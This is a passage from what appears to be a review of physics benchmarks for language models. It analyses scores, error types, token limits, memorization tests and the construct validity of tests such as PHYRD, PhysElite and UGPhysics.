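*PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 106 problems built from theoretical physics papers. In the 63 "Reproduce" problems, the model must derive a published result. In the 43 "Discover" problems, one of the paper's conditions has been changed, and the model must work out what follows. Most problems have four or five parts. The model gets credit for a part only if every required conclusion, derivation and condition is correct.

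The table shows how many Reproduce problems each model solved completely without tools, by field. The last two columns give the average percentage of parts solved and the percentage of whole problems solved.

| Model | Astrophysics (10) | Condensed matter (8) | High-energy (39) | Quantum (3) | Statistical (3) | Parts | Whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 25 | 2 | 3 | 88.3 | 68.3 |
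| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 6 | 5 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 86.9 | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 0 | 82.3 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 5 | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 84.3 | 52.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 8 | 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 79.7 | 49.2 |

Models score much lower on whole problems than on parts because one wrong part makes the whole problem incomplete. Of the 133 incomplete answers from all five models, 78 missed just one part. If GPT-5.6-Sol had an 88.3% chance of getting each part right, independently of the others, it would complete about 58% of the problems. It completed 68% because its errors tended to fall in the same problems. A low whole-problem score therefore doesn't show a separate weakness in long tasks, though it matters to anyone who needs the entire derivation to be right.

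The field scores are as unstable as the subject scores in earlier sections. Kimi K2.6 completed eight of ten astrophysics problems in Reproduce but only one of nine in Discover without tools. GLM-5.2 fell from eight of ten to three of nine. GPT-5.6-Sol did slightly better on the Discover problems, completing eight of nine.

#### What tools did and did not fix

The five models also attempted the Discover problems with tools for calculation and for finding papers. The share of problems they solved completely changed as follows:

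| Model | Without tools (%) | With tools (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.4 | 79.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 55.8 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 32.6 | 30.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 18.6 | 39.5 |

On problems that a model answered in both settings, calculation errors fell from 123 without tools to 67 with them, while conceptual errors rose slightly, from 70 to 75. The settings also differed in token limits and in the number of turns a model could take, so tools may not explain the whole change. But the pattern is plausible, because a program can check algebra but not whether the model has understood the problem.

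DeepSeek v4 Pro made a conceptual error of this kind, without tools, on a question about three polynomials, $Q$, $R$ and $S$. It found that each pair shares a root and concluded that all three share one. *PHYRD* gives a counterexample:

$$Q = (1-t)(1-2t)(1-3t), \quad R = (1-t)(1-4t), \quad S = (1-2t)(1-4t).$$

Here $Q$ and $R$ share the root $t = 1$, $Q$ and $S$ share $t = 1/2$, and $R$ and $S$ share $t = 1/4$, but all three have no common root. The model had overlooked an allowed case, as GPT-5.6-Sol did in the question about superconductivity.

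The models also failed in different ways. Of GPT-5.6-Sol's 31 wrong parts in Reproduce, 20 were incomplete or unsupported, such as a result stated without the derivation the question asked for. Of GLM-5.2's 47 wrong parts, 29 were calculation errors.

#### Tasks with less guidance

*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turned 100 papers from the journal *Physical Review Letters* into research tasks that state a goal but not a method. Models could run code but not search the web. GPT-5 graded their final answers and intermediate steps on a scale from 0 to 100. Of the six models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44.3, and Kimi K2.5 scored lowest, with 33.9. The other four, including GPT-5.4 (37.4), have since been superseded.

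Most of the models scored lower in astrophysics and statistical physics than in the other three fields. The researchers suggest that problems in these two fields are less standardized, so training data contains fewer methods to reuse. On PHYRD's Reproduce problems, however, astrophysics was the best field for two of the five models, including a later version of Kimi.

For most of the models, about half of the errors involved an unsuitable concept or formula. *PRL-BENCH* attributes these mainly to missing knowledge but did not test this by supplying the missing facts, as the KRUX experiments did. By contrast, 64% of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were classed as incomplete or unsupported answers.

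### Olympiad problems with diagrams

UGPhysics and the audited tests use text-only questions. *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 olympiad-level problems with diagrams from the practice materials of 15 prize-winning secondary-school students. The students scored 48.5%, and the best of 18 models, xAI's Grok-4.2, scored 33.7%. The table shows percent accuracy by subject for the students and the two best models.

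| Subject | Students | Grok-4.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanics | 47.6 | 34.0 | 27.2 |
| Electromagnetism | 42.3 | 26.6 | 20.9 |
| Thermodynamics | 51.7 | 35.4 | 33.1 |
| Modern physics | 54.2 | 33.0 | 24.7 |
| Optics | 57.3 | 25.4 | 21.3 |

Both models scored lowest in electromagnetism and optics. The students also did worst in electromagnetism, but optics was their best subject. They led Grok-4.2 by 32 points in optics and by 14 to 21 points in the other subjects. The low geometrical optics scores on UGPhysics had no such comparison with students. This one suggests that these models have a real weakness in optics problems with diagrams, but it doesn't show whether the same is true for the text-only questions in UGPhysics.

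The comparison with students is limited because they were used to problems of this type and their scores draw on their normal training records. The published totals also don't quite match the subject scores. Weighting the subject scores by number of questions would give Grok-4.2 about 31.6%.

In a sample of 100 wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.6, about two thirds were wrong because the model misread the physical situation or the diagram, or applied the wrong law. Algebra errors accounted for another 18, and purely numerical errors for six.

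#### Low scores and gold medals

The low overall scores on PhysElite are surprising given how well models do on real olympiad exams. *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 13 such exams from 2024 and 2025. The paper's own open model reached the gold-medal standard in 12 of them and came third overall, behind Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On PhysElite, those two models scored only 21.8% and 24.0%.

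A gold medal does not require a perfect score, so the two results can both be right. *PHYSELITE* suggests that the results also differ because developers train models on competition problems, which helps less with everyday practice material. It cites as evidence that most models did worse on medium problems than on hard ones, while the students' scores fell steadily with difficulty.

Some questions may also be faulty, because the team converted scanned pages to text, though people corrected the results. Oddly, OpenAI's o3-mini placed third with 26.2% although it was given no diagrams, ahead of GPT-5.2, which was given them. Until physicists audit a sample, the 33.7% is weak evidence of how well models solve olympiad problems.

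### Experiments in a simulator

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) tests models on problems where they have to measure the numbers that an ordinary physics question would supply in its text. The model works in a simulator of moving objects, where it can push things, let time pass and read positions or speeds. The 105 scenes cover classical mechanics, with tasks such as identifying the hollow sphere among several by how they roll.

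Each model had a limit of 5, 10, 15 or 20 rounds per scene. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 29.5% with 5 rounds to 66.7% with 20, the highest score of the seven models. GPT-5.5 stayed close to 50% whatever the limit.

One recurring mistake was answering too early. In one scene, the model had to find the angle at which an object on a slope starts to slide, which requires tilting the slope until the object moves. Instead, it read the slope's current angle and submitted that after two of its five rounds. Like GPT-5.6-Sol with the symmetry factors, it answered a related question instead of the one asked.

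Chan and colleagues conclude that models struggle more with long experimental procedures than with physical concepts, because most models scored below 30% on "hard" scenes with a single concept. Scores on scenes that combine several concepts do not fit this explanation. Among these, GPT-5.5 averaged 66.7% on basic scenes with long procedures and 41.7% on basic scenes with short ones. Each group has only 15 scenes, and the low scores may come from the scenes' topics, such as ladders and torque.

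Marking errors caused some failures here too. The researchers found 150 correct answers that the automatic marking had rejected, for example because a model wrote "2" instead of "object_2". These were about 5% of all runs, far too few to explain most of the failures.

### Complete investigations and open problems

*From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (Mao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can carry out a whole computational study. In each of the 50 tasks, the model is given a research question, chooses the methods, runs the calculations and writes a report. Most of the questions are about matter in intense or very short laser pulses. A study counts as complete if it provides the evidence its conclusion needs and establishes where that conclusion holds.

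Seven models attempted every task three times. The table shows the results for the four that completed the most studies, in percent.

| Model | Attempts completed | Tasks completed at least once | Tasks completed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.7 | 50.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 22.7 | 40.0 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 19.3 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.7 | 24.0 | 0.0 |

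Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6-Sol completed the same number of tasks at least once, but GPT-5.6-Sol was more consistent. Claude Opus 5's success depended more clearly on the task. If it had a 32.7% chance of completing any task on each attempt, it would complete about 70% of them at least once in three attempts and 3.5% all three times. The actual figures are 50% and 18%, so it completes some tasks fairly dependably and many others rarely or never.

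Of the attempts that earned at least eight out of ten for their individual steps, 36% were still incomplete. In one task, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly explained how laser intensity changes the direction in which an electron leaves an atom. Its calculation also indicated that the simplified model might fail at the highest intensities, but GPT-5.6-Sol did not resolve the problem or limit its conclusion. GPT-5.6-Sol also graded all the reports. Physicists agreed with 82% of the 200 individual judgments they checked, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

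Problems that nobody has solved are harder still. Ansari and colleagues gave agents built on GPT models, similar to agents that had settled open conjectures in mathematics, several open problems in theoretical physics. The agents made much less progress than on mathematics and did not fully solve any. The paper gives this result in a few sentences and does not name the problems. It also cites work by Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2026) in which AI helped solve an open problem in theoretical physics. The failure therefore applies to particular agents and problems as of September 2026, and is weak evidence about what newer models can do.

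## From an uneven score to a claim about capability

OpenAI's o1-mini correctly answered 42.2% of the 2,220 English derivation questions in UGPhysics, its lowest score on any of the four skills. This score suggests that the model derived textbook results unreliably, but not that it was unable to derive results in physics, since it answered more than 900 of the questions correctly. Even the first claim depends on several assumptions about the test.

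### Performance, capability and understanding

A capability is something a model can do reliably over a stated range of tasks under stated conditions. One example is deriving standard thermodynamic relations from a text question, without tools, in at least nine out of ten attempts. Changing any part of that description changes the claim. A model may be able to do this in English but not in Chinese, or only with an algebra program.

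A test score only records how a model performed on particular questions. Researchers have to infer capability, which also covers questions nobody has asked yet. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that this inference always relies on a theory of what being capable means, which most evaluations leave unstated. They compare language models with a program that detects a rare disease. Success is clearly defined for that program, which should find the disease when present and avoid false alarms among the patients it will serve. A broad benchmark mixes recall, language and several kinds of reasoning, so a higher score doesn't show which of these improved.

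*Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that a high score means little unless there is reason to believe it predicts performance on related real-world tasks.

Understanding is also different from reliability, because it concerns why a model succeeds. A pocket calculator multiplies reliably without understanding multiplication, and a student who understands it well may still make frequent slips.

### What the inference assumes

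The step from a low derivation score to a weak capability needs four premises:

- **The questions require derivation.** *UGPhysics* reports no human check of the skill labels that GPT-4o assigned.
- **The marking is right.** The 2026 audit found at least 18 faulty questions in a sample of 100, too few to explain most of the low scores from 2025.
- **The gap does not come from chance or the mix of questions.** Recall and derivation scores differ by far more than chance allows, and differences in subject explain only a small part of the gap.
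- **The conditions let the model show its ability.** A model can fail because it ran out of space or misread the required format.

A high score needs two more premises. The model must not have memorized the answers, and its success must carry over to new problems.

### Output limits and other conditions

The token limits in *UGPhysics* (4,096 for most models and 8,192 for reasoning models) cover both the working and the final answer, which comes last. If a model runs out of tokens during a long derivation, the grader finds no final answer and gives no mark, even if every line so far is correct. Recall questions rarely need more than a few lines, so the limits mainly affect derivations.

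Suppose a model with no limit on answer length would get 60% of recall questions and 60% of derivations right. If the limit cuts off 1% of its recall answers and 20% of its derivations, regardless of whether they would have been right, the model will score 59.4% on recall and 48% on derivation. The test would show an 11-point gap despite equal ability. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the longest answers tend to be on hard questions, many of which the model would have got wrong anyway.

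Output lengths on other tests show that the limit could matter. Qiu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1's output averaged 1,857 tokens on MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems), 5,372 on OlympiadBench and 6,308 on the graduate-level questions of GPQA. If answer lengths on GPQA followed a skewed (log-normal) distribution, as text lengths commonly do, between a fifth and a quarter of the answers would exceed 8,192 tokens. Xu and colleagues tested smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, but not DeepSeek-R1 itself.

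A token limit can also distort comparisons between models. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-30B wrote about 8,000 tokens per answer on average, compared with about 1,500 for Qwen2.5 models of similar size. A limit of 8,192 tokens would cut off many of Qwen3-30B's answers and hardly any of the Qwen2.5 models' answers.

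However, the limit is unlikely to be the main reason for low derivation scores in UGPhysics. If it mostly hurt long answers, the gap between recall and derivation scores should be largest for the models that write the longest answers, the DeepSeek model and o1-mini. They scored 26 and 27 points higher on recall than on derivation, while the gap was more than 30 points for both GPT-4o and Mistral Large, which are not reasoning models and usually write much shorter answers. The reasoning models' greater ability could, however, have hidden the limit's effect.

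#### Errors that do not average out

Benchmark scores also depend on the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) points out. Traditional test theory treats a person's mistakes as random errors that average out over many questions. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption fails for language models and add terms for systematic effects:

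$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the observed result on question $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the model's true ability on it. The next three terms are the effects of the question's wording, the model's settings and the surrounding context, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Asking more questions reduces the random error but not the other effects. A token limit is one of the settings, so a benchmark of 50,000 questions with the same limit would have the same bias.

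The format of the prompt can matter too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared its results on 14 benchmarks with earlier ones from a project called HELM. HELM's prompts included worked examples, and the paper's did not. On ten benchmarks, the two sets of results ranked the models similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would be perfect agreement). On the other four, where models had to write an answer that exactly matched a label, the average was 0.25. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets. UGPhysics also gave no worked examples, but GPT-4o reviewed the rejected answers and should have accepted some correct ones in an unexpected format.

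### Memorized answers

The contamination check described earlier tested whether models could continue UGPhysics items word for word. It flagged no items for three of the eight models. The highest rate was 0.75%, for Qwen2.5-Math-72B.

The flagged items were unusually easy for some models. Qwen2.5-Math-72B answered about 91% of its flagged items correctly, compared with 39.5% of all items. It may have memorized them, or they may have been standard exercises with predictable wording. Either way, removing all the flagged items would lower its total score only slightly, to about 39.1%.

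A low rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test only detects exact wording. A model could have learned the formula for the eddy-current brake from another book that uses different symbols, and still fail to continue the UGPhysics version word for word. The team also translated the exercises from Chinese into English itself, so a model that had learned an exercise from the Chinese book would probably not reproduce the English sentences.

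Later training may also hide what a model has memorized. Both of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models had a rate of exactly zero, while the three models from Alibaba's Qwen team had rates of 0.65% to 0.75%. DeepSeek's further training may only have changed how the models continue a piece of text, since it does not remove the original training data.

The test can also produce false positives. A model can guess the end of a phrase such as "where $k$ is the Boltzmann constant" without having seen the problem, so a match does not prove that the problem was in its training data.

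None of these results apply to the frontier models of 2026. Xu and colleagues put the UGPhysics questions and solutions online in 2025, so newer models could have trained on them. Memorization is unlikely to explain everything these models can do, because GPT-5.6-Sol scored 87.5% on the corrected version of CritPt, whose official answers are secret. But that result does not show how much memorization contributed to the model's UGPhysics score.

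### Altered numbers and wording

A model that has memorized the answer to a problem should get it wrong when the numbers change. *ABench-Physics* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 100 physics problems and on versions of them with different numbers. Every model scored 19 to 28 points lower on the altered versions, with an average drop of 22.5. The researchers conclude that models often match familiar patterns instead of working through the algebra.

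The drop does not show this, because the scoring was stricter for the altered problems. A model got credit only if it solved all three versions of a problem. Suppose a model memorizes nothing and has a 75% chance of solving any version. It will solve all three only 42% of the time ($0.75^3 \approx 0.42$), a drop of 33 points.

The table compares this prediction with the actual results for five of the models, in percent.

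| Model | Original problems | Three versions, if chances were equal and independent | Three versions, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 79 | 49 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 77 | 46 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 75 | 42 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 59 | 21 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49 | 12 | 22 |

All 15 models did better than the prediction. One would expect this even without memorization if the models find some problems consistently easy and others consistently hard. Measuring memorization would require comparing accuracy on the original with average accuracy on single altered versions, which Zhang and colleagues do not report. Their results do show that the models were unreliable, because a model that solves a problem with one set of numbers and fails with another does not have a dependable capability, whatever the cause.

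New numbers can also change the problem itself. Changing numbers "modifies the mathematical constraints", as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes about similar tests in mathematics. Physics has many such cases. Suppose a block starts at rest on a 30° slope with a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.4. It slides down with acceleration

$$a = g(\sin 30^\circ - \mu\cos 30^\circ) \approx 1.5\ \text{m/s}^2.$$

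If $\mu$ is 0.7, friction holds the block still and its acceleration is zero, but the same formula gives about $-1.0\ \text{m/s}^2$, which would mean the block accelerates uphill. The software behind ABench-Physics creates new versions of a problem by changing numbers in the worked solution. Unless someone checks for cases like this, such a program could produce a wrong reference answer and mark a correct response wrong.

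#### Looking at which wrong answer a model gives

A more informative method is to check whether the model repeats the old answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) applies this test to school mathematics. It takes questions that a model already answers correctly and makes two versions of each. One changes a single number, so the answer should change, and the other only rewords the question, so the answer should stay the same. A model that relies on memory may give the original answer to the first version, while one that works out the answer should change it only when the number changes.

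Models often make this kind of error on logic puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known puzzles and slightly altered versions. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered ones. Many of their errors came from repeating the original puzzle's solution. Prompts that asked for structured thinking helped, but the models still did worse on the altered puzzles.

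These were models from 2025 or earlier, and none of the puzzles tested physics. But GPT-5.6-Sol made a similar mistake in 2026 when it used a wavelength that the double-slit question had ruled out. So a strong model can still replace an unusual problem with a more familiar one.

### Transfer to new problems

Simulators can produce an almost unlimited supply of problems that no model has seen. Prabhudesai and colleagues wrote a program that combines pulleys, slopes, springs, rockets and other parts into random scenes. A physics simulator calculates what happens, and the program turns the result into a question, such as how fast a block is moving after three seconds.

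The researchers compared models' accuracy on these questions with their accuracy on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad. The rank correlation was 0.79, so models that did better on one set usually did better on the other. For $n$ models without ties, this correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. It compares only the order of the models, not their scores. Qwen3-30B solved 14.8% of the simulator questions and 35.6% of the olympiad problems, so neither score would be a good estimate of the other.

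Much of the correlation between the two tests may come from general ability, since larger models tend to do better on every test. So although the correlation is good evidence that a ranking carries over to new mechanics problems, it is weak evidence that either test measures a skill in mechanics separate from general ability.

#### Training that carried over and training that did not

Prabhudesai and colleagues also trained five models on the simulator questions, rewarding correct final answers. All five improved by about 4 to 8 points on the olympiad problems, none of which were in this training. The olympiad set has only 77 questions, so chance could explain any one of these gains but is less likely to explain all five.

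One olympiad problem shows what changed. A satellite in a circular orbit moves at speed $v_0$, and its engine accidentally gives it a push $\Delta v$ straight toward Earth. The task is to find the smallest ratio $\beta = \Delta v/v_0$ that lets the satellite escape. Before the training, the model subtracted the push from the orbital speed, as if the two pointed in opposite directions, and reached an answer of 0.41. Afterward, it combined them at right angles. Since the escape speed is $\sqrt{2}\,v_0$, this gives

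$$\sqrt{v_0^2 + (\beta v_0)^2} = \sqrt{2}\,v_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta = 1.$$

The simulator questions did not include this problem, so the model seems to have learned something more general about how to set up problems about motion in two directions.

A higher simulator score did not always come with a higher olympiad score. When the researchers instead trained Qwen2.5-32B to imitate about 200,000 solutions from stronger models, its simulator score rose from 14.0% to 16.0%, but its olympiad score fell from 19.8% to 15.9%, a difference of about three questions.

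Training also makes the two scores harder to compare. After the reward-based training, Qwen2.5-32B beat Qwen3-30B, which did not have this training, on the simulator questions (21.9% to 14.8%) but trailed it on the olympiad problems (25.2% to 35.6%). When only one of two models has practiced a benchmark's type of question, their scores on that benchmark are therefore a poor guide to how they compare on other problems.

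#### Right answers from the wrong model

A solver can also reach a correct answer while misunderstanding the situation. If a block rests on a movable wedge, for example, a solver might treat the two as one solid body and still get the right number for some questions. To find such questions, the researchers removed parts of each scene or glued them together, then reran the simulation. If the answer stayed the same, they discarded the question.

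The filter removed about 15% of the questions. Qwen2.5-3B solved 5.7% of the olympiad problems before training, 7.1% after training on unfiltered questions and 13.2% after training on filtered ones. UGPhysics has no comparable filter, so some of its correct answers may come from oversimplified physics.

#### Invented laws of physics

New scenes still obey familiar laws, which models have read about many times. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) therefore argues that even problems with altered numbers can't show whether a model is doing physics, and it tests models on invented worlds with different laws. A model that applies real physics to such a world is probably relying on memory instead of the evidence it was given.

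In *DiscoverPhysics*, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 simulated worlds on the same principle. In some, gravity varies with an unfamiliar power of distance, and in others, hidden particles affect the visible ones. The model proposes experiments, studies the resulting motion, and then must explain the law in words and write it as a program.

Tests should score a model's explanation separately from its predictions, because either score alone can give a very different impression of the model. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested 14 models on finding a formula for how strongly gold absorbs neutrons at different energies. Qwen3.7-Max's formula fitted the data best, beating even the strongest published one. But it included a second absorption peak near 47 eV that was not in the data, so it scored zero for scientific validity. On a question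 about the proton's structure, eight models scored zero for fit, but seven of them got full marks for validity.

These tasks are much harder than undergraduate exercises. A model that can't discover an invented law may still be able to use known laws reliably, which is all many users need.

### A student and a model with the same scores

Suppose a student and a model take UGPhysics and get the same questions right, each scoring 64% on recall and 39% on derivation. A teacher would probably conclude that the student remembers more physics than she can use and needs practice with longer problems. The teacher would also expect her to be able to explain the derivations she got right and repeat them with different symbols.

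None of this is in the scores. It comes from experience of how people learn. A student who correctly finds the work done by a gas at constant temperature has most likely understood the integral, because few students memorize hundreds of final formulas. If the teacher then asks about a gas that expands with $pV^2 = C$, where $C$ is a constant, she can probably adapt the method:

$$W = \int_{V_1}^{V_2}\frac{C}{V^2}\,dV = C\left(\frac{1}{V_1}-\frac{1}{V_2}\right).$$

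A language model might have memorized the first result, so its correct answer alone is weaker evidence that it could do the second calculation. A model can also be more capable than a wrong answer suggests. A student who fails an easy derivation will usually fail harder ones, but a model may fail the easy one because of an odd format or a slip and then solve the harder ones. The teacher's conclusions about a model's weaknesses are therefore no more reliable than those about its strengths.

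In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a formal argument. They define an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts all possible examples into right and wrong. People misinterpret concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake every time. An exam can therefore use a small "keystone" set of questions that no one who misunderstands the concept in one of these ways would answer entirely correctly.

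The keystone questions are a valid test of a model's understanding if models can misunderstand a concept only in ways that people can. If models can misunderstand it in other ways, a model could answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong. The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the same name.

### What could explain an uneven profile

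#### Missing understanding

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time when asked to create an example of it and 40% when asked to edit one. They also gave wrong answers to about 28% of yes/no questions about whether something was an example, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The paper reports this result as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.

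GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to write lines that followed it, and then recognized that its own lines did not rhyme. A person who gave that explanation would probably not fail this way.

Contrary to this view, high recall and low derivation scores on UGPhysics don't establish that models can state laws they don't understand, because the benchmark's recall and derivation questions mostly concern different things. Mancoridis and colleagues compared how well models define a concept with how well they use it. A similar physics test would ask a model to state a law, recognize when it applies, and then derive something from it.

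Their results are also for models from 2024 and early 2025, and they include no human scores on the same tasks. Some of the mistakes they describe are ones that people who understood the concept would not make, but others could be ordinary slips. In another test, models produced an example and then judged whether it was valid. DeepSeek-R1 rarely contradicted itself, yet it failed to use concepts about as often as the other models, so its errors look more like a consistent misunderstanding. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of cases, so it seems not to have had one settled interpretation.

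#### Faulty tests

Others would blame the uneven scores on the tests. A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and few benchmark designers examine this thoroughly. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences with the help of 29 experts. Only 53.4% of the benchmark papers gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

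The choice of questions can be a problem even if every question is sound. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles larger ones. Exercise books similarly favor problems with neat answers, and UGPhysics then removed problems without a definite answer. Its derivation score may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles messy problems that require approximations.

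Tests named for different skills may also fail to measure those skills separately. Desai and colleagues tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that rankings on "reasoning" tests agreed about as well with rankings on "knowledge" tests as with rankings on other reasoning tests. They then predicted whether individual answers were correct, using either one ability for a pair of tests or a separate ability for each test. They measured accuracy as the chance of ranking a randomly chosen correct answer above an incorrect one. Using separate abilities improved accuracy by only 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning tests, so there was no sign of a boundary between reasoning and knowledge.

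The format of a test sometimes mattered more than its subject. Among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. This is another reason why separate UGPhysics scores for each answer type would be useful.

However, Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability, and that effect could hide smaller differences between knowledge and reasoning. Faulty tests also cannot explain some failures, such as GPT-5.6-Sol's repeated mistake with the symmetry factors.

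#### Many-sided capability

A third view is that uneven scores are normal, because physics takes several abilities and no model has them all to the same degree. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) takes this view and estimates each model's ability along several dimensions, independently of how many questions of each kind a benchmark contains.

Jo and Wilson describe a simple version from educational testing. Each question requires certain skills, and a test-taker either has or lacks each one. The chance of a correct answer is

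$$P(\text{correct}) = \begin{cases}1-s & \text{with all the required skills,}\\ g & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s$ is the chance of a slip and $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess or shortcut. Suppose $s$ is 10% and $g$ is 5%, and a derivation needs recall, a correct set-up and algebra. A model that lacks only the algebra would score 90% on recall and 5% on derivation. One missing skill can therefore produce a very uneven profile, even if the model is good at everything else.

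It is hard to tell which skill a model lacks. Jo and Wilson tested seven open models on eight language tasks and analyzed the same answers under different theories of which skills each task requires. Several models did badly at recommending movies. Under a theory that assigned this task to social reasoning, those models got low social reasoning scores. Their scores were much higher under a theory that included world knowledge as a separate skill, because part of the failure was then attributed to world knowledge.

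UGPhysics has the same problem because each question has a single skill label. Experts could instead mark every skill that each question needs. Researchers could then fit competing explanations to half the questions and see which better predicts the models' answers to the other half.
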